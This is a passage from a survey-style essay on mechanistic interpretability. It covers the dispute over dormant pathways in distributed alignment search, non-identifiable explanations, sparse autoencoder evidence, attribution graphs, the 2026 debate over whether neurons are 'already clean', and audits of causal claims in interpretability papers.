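A drop of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Patching the direction in the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the direction's effect vanished when the team removed the part that later layers cannot read. In a similar test, the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the team removed the part that the three name movers cannot read.

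The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of control on saliency maps. An MLP with random weights has presumably learned nothing about names. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two communicating components. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected from its output.

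They found a similar effect with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching along one direction in an MLP could make the model place a landmark in another city, even where patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They showed that such patches are closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one MLP's weights. Other researchers had been puzzled that ROME works even on layers that don't seem to store the fact. If an edit can open a dormant pathway, its success is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

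In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so even a genuine direction will often have a disconnected part.

They try to prove this by applying the test for disconnected parts to *h*₃ itself. The vector (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part cannot affect the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, but the second can. Patching with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so *h*₃ would fail the test, even though everybody agrees that it is the one neuron that carries the signal.

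Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, but this calculation uses (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter. If we lengthen it to 1, the hidden activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so *h*₃ passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that adjusting the lengths would strengthen their case, but in this example it removes the difference. But (1, 1, 0) passes in the same way, so a network with a single output is too simple for this test to separate a genuine direction from a spurious one.

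Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. Patching along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, and they would read such a low IIA as a failure to find anything. In *Interpretability at Scale*, IIA was around 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input. Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the percentage drop in logit difference. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%, but the model's behaviour hardly changes. In the experiment on facts, Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model repeat the source run's answer, which is not an interesting algorithm.

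Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about the 4.2%. They consider it significant when a single component removes almost half of the logit difference, because several components usually contribute to one signal. Three such components together would change the answer. They also tested their IOI directions on names and sentence templates not used in training, so the objection that they tested on training data applies only to the experiment on facts.

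Each side concedes a good deal. Makelov and colleagues admit that calling an explanation illusory requires a definition of the true one, and that nobody has a satisfactory definition. They argue that the MLP is unlikely to contain two signals that cancel out, but they don't rule it out. They add that the distinction between genuine and spurious directions is artificial in their three-neuron network, because rotating the axes makes (1, 1, 0) play the role of *h*₃. They also accept that DAS can find genuine directions, as it did in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues agree that the effect in MLPs will be common, acknowledge that IIA has limitations, and say that the criticism improved their understanding of DAS. Geiger had helped write parts of the original paper, and all three of its authors commented on a draft of the reply.

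The two teams largely agree on the measurements. When Wu's team repeated the IOI experiment, IIA was about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. But the two teams disagree about whether a direction that changes the output is thereby part of the explanation. The experiment with random weights seems the hardest evidence to reconcile with Wu's view that such directions are simply facts about how the network works, and Wu's team doesn't discuss it in the main text of their reply. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS on the residual stream, which later components can't bypass, and checking by other means what the direction does.

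### Several explanations that pass every test

Even without dormant pathways, a network may pass the same tests for several incompatible explanations. This is non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Even on paper, there is more than one way to compute it:

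- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Researchers can look for the network's method by finding a circuit first and then working out what its parts do, or by writing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. When they started from algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to match an algorithm to the network.

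Some rival explanations differ only in their labels. Suppose a neuron is highly active unless both inputs are false. If high activity means "true", the neuron computes "A or B", and if it means "false", the neuron computes "neither A nor B". Two circuits that use different neurons, or two algorithms that compute different intermediate results, are more serious rivals because they make different claims about what the network does.

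XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to tell explanations apart. Language models accept vastly more inputs, but they also have far more components that could make up a rival explanation. We therefore can't infer from Méloux's counts how many explanations fit a circuit in GPT-2. The counts do show that an explanation can score perfectly and still be wrong about the mechanism, and that researchers who stop at the first explanation that passes may never discover the error.

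To match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations, researchers need an alignment map, such as the rotation that DAS learns. A rotation is linear, meaning that it only takes weighted sums of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, they can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce any output, given a suitable activation.

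The reason is roughly that if an activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the algorithm's variables from it, even if the network never does. If the later layers can produce any output, the map can also convert the altered variables into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, much as Hewitt and Liang's larger probes learned the task themselves.

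Sutter and colleagues tested this on untrained networks with random weights. With non-linear maps, they reached an IIA of over 80% on the task of comparing pairs of shapes, and 100% on the IOI task with random-weight versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. The smallest trained Pythia models can't do the IOI task, but the team could still match them to an algorithm that does. Earlier work with DAS had found the algorithm easier to match to a network's first layer than to later ones, but this difference disappeared when Sutter's team used more powerful maps.

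They also found that as a Pythia model's training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score on the IOI task. So the complexity of the map seems to indicate something about what the model has learned, even when IIA does not.

### Restricting the maps, or living with several answers

Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply if only linear maps are allowed. But researchers have found evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss these. Anyone who allows more complex maps has to decide how much extra complexity a higher IIA justifies, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide this.

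Requiring the map to be linear is not a complete safeguard either. The directions that Makelov's team found were linear, and one of them passed through an MLP with random weights. A control like Hewitt and Liang's would help with both problems. Researchers could fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and count only the trained network's improvement over that baseline. An improvement would show that the trained network contributes something, but if two candidate algorithms both improved on the baseline, researchers could not tell from this control which one the network uses.

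Another response is to accept several explanations. Some are compatible because they describe the same process in more or less detail. Wu and colleagues go further. They compare the three-neuron network to the formula *x* − *x* + *x*, which can be read as copying *x* in two different ways, and they regard having both readings as a normal consequence of causal abstraction. Accepting several explanations works less well when they disagree about the order of the steps. In the addition example, the chosen neurons hold either *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*, and a single well-chosen swap would show which.

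Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to help people predict and control a network, even if other explanations do too. By this standard, Wang's successful prediction that GPT-2 would make more mistakes when both names were repeated counts in favour of the IOI circuit, whether or not another circuit would have predicted the same. The standard is reasonable for correcting one known fault, but less reassuring for predicting what a model will do in an untested situation, where explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree. For people who need a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues propose stricter criteria, or several kinds of criteria at once.

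In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work in the same way, without choosing an explanation for either. They note that an algorithm must match a network to explain it, but that a match doesn't guarantee the network follows the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter to the task, then compare the networks' internal activations. If they can't tell one network's variants from the other's, they conclude that the two networks share an interpretation.

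They checked the method on transformers they had built to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sorted the list and two counted the numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, so the method distinguished the two approaches. On the IOI task, they compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models. Average similarity was at least 0.73 within each family and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

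The comparison still depends on circuits. To make variants for the IOI task, Sun and Toneva altered components that earlier researchers had placed outside the circuit, so an error in the circuit would carry over into the comparison. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

### Choosing the variables

Every test in this section requires someone to choose the variables first, because the mathematics of causal inference takes them as given and can't be used to choose them. The choice was easy in the addition example, where the variable was the sum of two numbers. It is much harder when a researcher claims that an attention head makes a model truthful. "Truthful" could mean that an answer is correct, that it matches the model's own information, or that it admits uncertainty. Each definition requires different pairs of prompts,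 and therefore a different experiment.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. Whether obesity causes early death is a well-defined causal question only once someone says how people's weight would change, because surgery, exercise and illness have different effects. More data would not settle which change is meant. The problem is easy to overlook in neural networks because a researcher can set an activation to ten decimal places while still being unsure what it stands for.

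Choosing variables also means choosing which parts of the model to treat as units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on treating heads and MLPs as meaningful units. If researchers could freely mix activations from different components, it would be much harder to call the direction in the MLP spurious. They defend the assumption with evidence that heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs, such as moving information through a text and recalling facts. This is a good reason, but the assumption is still a judgement about which descriptions are useful, and the patching experiments can't confirm it.

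The choice of causal variables is partly subjective but not arbitrary, because once researchers define a variable, an intervention can disprove a hypothesis about it. Other people can also check the definition if researchers write it in ordinary language, have several people use it to label a sample of examples, and publish the labelling procedure with the code. Disagreements between the labellers would show where the definition is vague. Methods that discover variables automatically still involve subjective choices, since someone selects the data, decides what form a variable may take, and judges whether the results make sense.

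## Claims about features and the evidence offered for them

The most popular way to let a program choose the variables is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations in terms of features. Researchers turned to SAEs around 2023 because individual neurons, a network's hidden units, often seemed to have no single meaning. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron belongs to many patterns.

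For an activation *h*, an SAE computes a long list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

reconstruction = *b* + *Dz*

Here *b* is a constant and each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping few features active. It doesn't reward the SAE for finding features that the model's later layers use, so researchers need other evidence that those layers use a feature.

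What evidence they need depends on what they want to say about the feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, separate four kinds of claim. Take a feature that seems to concern sentiment. A researcher might say that it is active on positive reviews, that it helps predict whether a review is positive, that editing it makes the model write more positively, or that the model itself uses it to judge reviews. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each:

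| Claim | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The label predicts when the feature is active on new examples | The label also survives near misses and counterexamples, and doesn't fit similar features |
| Prediction | The feature beats a relevant baseline on new data | The baseline had the same information, and the result generalises |
| Control | Editing the feature improves the task, and researchers measure side effects | The edit beats other ways of steering, chosen with equal care, and its effect persists |
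| Mechanism | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Researchers also control for reconstruction error and test other pathways |

In this scheme, a change in behaviour without adequate controls is only weak evidence of a mechanism.

### Top examples and automated labels

The simplest evidence for a feature's meaning is a list of the passages that activate it most strongly. If the top 20 are all about God, a researcher labels the feature "God". These passages come from ordinary runs, so they show when the unmodified model activates the feature. But they may be a tiny and unrepresentative share of all the passages that activate it. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, explains that a supposed "God" feature might also respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection.

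Examples can also make a feature look more confusing than it is. In a comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics looking at a direction that tracks entropy. To the researcher, the examples might look unrelated, even though the direction has one precise meaning.

Researchers can test a feature's label by using it to make predictions. One language model reads passages with the feature's activations marked and writes a description, which serves as the label. Another model sees only the description and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score. A wrong label can fail this test, but an imprecise one may still score well if the test is easy. For example, if a feature is active only on text about tennis but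 is labelled "sport", the label will easily separate tennis reports from random passages, since few random passages are about sport. If the test included football reports, the model would wrongly predict that the feature is active on them, which would show that the label is too broad.

A high score does not show that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues, whose work Lamsiyah and colleagues review, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In several settings, the average scores were similar to those for trained models. Some features in trained models clearly reflect what the models learned, but researchers can't tell from the average score which ones do, or how many.

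An inactive feature is also hard to interpret, because a more specialised feature can activate in its place. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already encodes that information. A researcher who relied on the first feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the initial S.

All this evidence concerns what makes a feature active. Like a successful probe, even a perfect label does not show whether any later layer uses the feature.

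### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and the choice affects which ones it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved features between a smaller and a larger SAE trained on the same model. If adding a feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one improves the reconstruction, the feature must carry information that the smaller one lacked. If the smaller SAE already had a version of the feature, adding it counts the same information twice and makes the reconstruction worse. Roughly one third of the features in the larger SAE were missing from the smaller one.

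A researcher who finds no feature for a concept can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it, since a larger dictionary might contain one. But larger dictionaries don't simply add missing basic units. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, it split many of them into parts. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into parts that included science, Germany and fame.

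These results count against treating the features of any one SAE as the units in which the model computes. The features may still be real, since two SAEs can capture different levels of detail and both be accurate. But a claim that "the model uses feature 4,012" needs more support than the feature's presence in a dictionary.

The number of features an SAE may use per input also affects which features it finds. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment by Chen and colleagues on artificial data made from 128 known features. An SAE allowed to use 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of the 128, while one allowed to use 50 recovered only 23.4%. Researchers couldn't detect a failure like this in a language model by counting, because nobody has a list of its true features. The training text matters too. In *understanding and steering llama 3*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes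 building an SAE for Llama-3-8B. The company tried several datasets and found that a collection of chatbot conversations gave the most effective features for chat applications. That is a sensible way to choose a tool, but a different purpose would presumably have led to a different dictionary.

### Steering

In steering, a researcher strengthens or weakens a feature while the model runs and observes the output. If strengthening a supposed French feature makes the model answer in French, this is evidence that the direction can influence the language of the reply.

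One complication is that an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. Suppose the activation is (10, 4), the SAE's reconstruction is (9, 4), and we want to strengthen a feature with direction (0, 1) by 3. If we put the edited reconstruction into the model, the activation becomes (9, 7). The first number has changed too, although the feature has nothing to do with it, and we can't tell which change altered the output. We can avoid this by adding only the edit to the original activation:

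new activation = *h* + *D* × (new feature strengths − old feature strengths)

This gives (10, 7). Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the correction but note that the edited activation may still be one the model would never produce.

Steering a feature can't show that the model normally uses it, since the edit may work through an otherwise dormant pathway. The model may also use a feature even when steering it has only a weak effect, because other components may compensate for the edit.

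For someone who only wants to control a model, none of this matters much, and the relevant comparison is with simpler methods. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, Gurgurov and colleagues compared ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reply in a chosen language. The simplest took the average activation on text in that language, subtracted the average on other text, and added the difference to the residual stream. It scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while a version that used SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods intervened at different layers, so this doesn't prove that the SAE caused the gap, but it would be odd to cite successful steering as a special achievement of SAE features when the simpler method scored higher.

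The size of an effect can depend heavily on the prompt. In another study that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, interventions on sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B improved the F1 score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

Steering tests one feature at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to describe how features affect each other. The first step is to train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, whose calculations pass through features instead of neurons.

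For a given prompt, the researchers then fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model, and add an error term wherever the transcoders' output differs from the real MLPs' output. The replacement now gives exactly the original's answer on that prompt. Because the attention weights are fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

attribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later one

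A program calculates these products, discards the small ones and draws the rest as a graph from the prompt to the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to features that raise the score of "Austin". This graph was a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested it by suppressing the Texas features in that model and adding California features from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

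In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, a podcast interview, Ameisen compares this kind of test to the way biologists study a mouse.

The graph and the intervention support different claims. The products in the graph are exact, but they describe the replacement model. Without the error terms, even the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next word as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match but does not explain why they differed. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also does not show why the model attended where it did, which is the main question for some behaviours. The swap from Texas to California took place in the original model, so it is direct evidence that those features can determine which capital the model names, but it does not confirm every arrow in the graph. Lamsiyah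 and colleagues would use such graphs to choose which connections to test, then check whether each downstream feature responds as the graph predicts.

The Anthropic team said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples therefore come from the more successful cases, and we shouldn't take them as typical.

### The dispute over "already clean" networks

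On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, challenged the reason for building feature dictionaries. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples of polysemantic ones. He had helped create the view he was challenging, as he co-wrote the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and started OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons automatically. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

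Cammarata now says the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is better evidence than a list of strong examples because it includes both unexpected successes and cases where the label correctly predicts no response. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

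Cammarata thinks that a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training, which he calls recursive generalization. For example, a language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He attributes the messier neurons in InceptionV1's last layers to faults in its design. He says that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

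Earlier work on the same model supports the opposite conclusion. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs divided some polysemantic neurons in the early layers into parts with clearer meanings, and found curve detectors that nobody had seen by examining single neurons. Cammarata's design faults concern the later layers, so they don't explain these early-layer results. But dividing a neuron's responses into neat groups doesn't show that the network treats the groups separately.

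#### What the 90% counts

The number that attracted most attention came from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron in this model can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

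News reports compared this with an earlier figure of about 2%, from a 2023 OpenAI project that found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models. The earlier one counts neurons and the newer one counts poles, so a neuron that responds positively to cats and negatively to tax law could count as two poles with clear meanings instead of one neuron with a mixed meaning. The tests also differ. In 2023, a neuron passed if an automated label predicted its activations well enough, so a neuron with a single obvious meaning would fail if the labelling model described it badly. The newer audits judged whether a neuron's responses amounted to one job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also warned against reading the two numbers as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

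The closest to a fair comparison is between two figures for GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference from the earlier 1.7%. But the criterion and the tools both changed, and the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from each.

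Cammarata puts little weight on a precise percentage. He says the figure depends on how closely related two meanings must be to count as one, and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he looks only at strong activations, in small samples, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

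#### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and said several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

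Two people could agree on every activation of the "iy" neuron and still disagree about how many jobs it has. Cammarata counts "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job because the second grew out of the first. Someone who thinks a meaning should be visible in the text to a reader who doesn't know the training history would count two.

A loose definition also makes it too easy to find a unifying description after the fact. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests that all six are made in Italy. That might be the neuron's real function, but an inventive person can find something in common between almost any six objects. To find out, researchers have to predict responses that nobody has looked at yet. If the description is right, Italian washing machines should activate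 the neuron and German sports cars should not. In a real example from Cammarata, one neuron responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr".

Nanda's other worry was about completeness. Even if researchers understand much of what a neuron does, they may be unable to guarantee that they have seen all of it, and a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. Measuring the percentage of readable neurons cannot resolve this worry, because the worry concerns the behaviour of the whole network and the small part of each neuron's activity that the label leaves out.

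#### The evidence published since

Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The team did run interventions, but on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results don't replicate the 90%. The results aren't independent either, since Cammarata is one of the five authors.

They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, at least for typical text. It does less to answer Nanda, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million passages would hardly affect the average loss.

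Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which neurons caused them and which neurons used the result. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. This method compares inputs by how the network processes them rather than by whether they look similar to a person, so the question is harder to settle by choosing a convenient description. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

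Finally, they had AI agents describe neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easier. A more informative test replaced a neuron's real activations with values that a model had simulated from the description alone. This undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The test covered only strong activations, but it shows that the description captured much of the neuron's contribution to the rest of the network. Like causal scrubbing, it checks an explanation by replacing activations according to that explanation and running the network.

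*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar view by examining neurons' outputs. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it raises the score of "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not test Cammarata's estimate, because the figure would not count a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts in different cases.

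In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In the survey's terms, these results are evidence about control and prediction, and they could hold regardless of what the neurons mean.

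Two earlier results also support the case for neurons in Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found circuits of neurons that were as sparse as circuits of SAE features. In the MIB benchmark, SAE features did no better than neurons at locating known variables. Even if neurons are no worse than SAE features, both could be poor units for explaining a particular behaviour, so researchers would still have to test that behaviour's circuit.

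## What published papers claim and what they state in support

After patching an attention head, a researcher could write that the patch changed the model's answer, that the head stores a fact, or that the head is *the* mechanism for recalling that fact. Each claim is stronger than the last, though the experiment is the same. In 2026, two teams checked whether the causal claims in published papers match the evidence and assumptions behind them.

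### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest, association, covers how things vary together when nobody interferes. The second, intervention, covers what happens when someone changes one of those things. The highest, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself answer a question at a higher one.

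Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, apply these levels to a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Can a probe predict refusal from a layer's activations? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
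| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that tricked the model into complying, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have produced a refusal in that run | The same change works on other prompts |

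In Pearl's notation, a probe compares *p*(refusal | *h*) with *p*(refusal), where *h* is the activation. An intervention compares *p*(refusal | do(*h* = *h′*)) with *p*(refusal), where "do" means that the researcher set the activation to *h′* instead of observing that value. The two comparisons can have different results, for example when an earlier layer influences both *h* and the refusal.

Joshi and colleagues argue that causal interpretations often "outrun the evidence". They are especially strict about counterfactuals. In Pearl's account, evaluating a counterfactual means inferring the hidden circumstances of the case, changing the variable, and working out the result with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say activation patching only changes the variable, so most "counterfactual" claims in the field are claims about interventions.

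This seems too strict for a single activation, because a network can be rerun exactly, leaving no hidden circumstances to infer. The difficulty remains for a concept such as honesty, because nobody knows exactly which activations correspond to it. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching answers a counterfactual question.

### How often the wording goes further than the method

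To measure the problem, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They assigned one level to the method behind each claim and another to its wording. "Correlates with" counted as level 1, "mediates" as level 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as level 3. Then

gap = level of the wording − level of the method (or 0 if this is negative)

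The gap between claim and evidence is 2 when a researcher trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" sentiment, and 1 when a researcher patches some attention heads and calls them "the circuit".

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap, including 12.4% with a gap of 2. Gaps were most common in papers on finding circuits, at 64% on average, and least common in papers on practical applications, at 35%. Claims in abstracts had gaps as often as claims elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps.

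The study also comes closest to counting how often researchers intervene. About four in five of the claims (150 of 186) rested on an intervention, as the usual definitions of the field require. The more common problem was wording that overstated what an intervention had shown. The other 36 claims rested on observation alone and were more exaggerated, with 23 using the strongest wording. The sample wasn't random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

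The 53.5% figure is rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding with human oversight, and a check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16% of them. When seven models, including Opus, then coded all the claims from the same fixed instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus's second coding gave 42%. Joshi and colleagues give 47 to 54% as their robust range, but it reflects only whether a few conventional phrases count. The disagreement between models suggests a much wider range.

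The wording also probably doesn't always mean what the coding assumes. A paper that said a layer "may encode" something got the same level as one that said it does. "The circuit" may mean only the one the authors found. Even if it means the only circuit, that is a claim about uniqueness, and Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that confusing existence with uniqueness is not a mismatch of levels.

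The paper also includes a checklist on which authors state what they measured, compare the level of their method with that of their claim, and list the alternatives they haven't ruled out. The checklist puts "X encodes Y" at the level of association, but the instructions for the pilot study put "encodes" at the counterfactual level. By the checklist, the probing claim about sentiment would have no gap. Since the word has two senses within one paper, two research groups can easily use it differently too.

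Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. Their study measures how easily someone could read too much into a claim. One paper they used to calibrate the coding described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, which went beyond its method, yet several groups have replicated its findings.

### The assumptions behind each method

Careful wording doesn't remove the need for identification assumptions. Lin and Liu list the main ones for four families of methods:

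| Method | Evidence usually reported | Assumptions | Why the evidence doesn't test them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output | The components found cover every causal pathway; the patch opens no dormant pathway; the measure captures the behaviour | The effect may travel through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| SAEs | Effect of steering a feature | The dictionary matches the model's own features and misses none that matter; each feature has one meaning and cannot be split | A direction can affect the output without being one of the model's own units |
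| Causal abstraction | Interchange intervention accuracy | The match between algorithm and network survives interventions; the search finds genuine matches | The search may produce a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept occupies a few neurons or directions; the ablation removes all of it; the behaviour reflects the concept | A concept spread across the network may survive the ablation |

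These assumptions can fail in practice. For example, Leask and colleagues' experiments with SAEs of different sizes are evidence against the assumption that features cannot be split.

In May 2026 Lin and Liu published an audit of whether researchers state such assumptions. They chose ten papers from the four families, and one person coded each paper on four questions:

1. Does the abstract make a causal claim, and does it say what would justify it?
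2. Does the main text state the identification assumptions?
3. Does the paper include a test that could prove the claim wrong?
4. Do the authors offer a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions?

None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Two abstracts made an explicit causal claim and eight implied one, but none gave the basis for the claim. The coder found that three papers included a partial test that could prove a claim wrong, and none included a full one.

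Five papers used a validation score as causal support without separating the score from the assumptions the causal claim depends on. Three more discussed the score's limits but didn't clearly separate the two. Only Makelov and colleagues' paper on dormant pathways and Canby and colleagues' study of probing did, and both mainly criticise existing methods.

The five papers that relied on a validation score are better evidence of a problem than the absence of a dedicated assumptions section. Interpretability researchers had never adopted such sections, which are a convention from economics, and authors can state an assumption under any heading. The count of five, however, depends on how well the coder understood each paper.

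### Checking the audit against the papers

Lin and Liu get several facts about the papers wrong. They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads in GPT-2, but the circuit has 26. They also say that the features in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) came from GPT-2, but those features came from a one-layer transformer.

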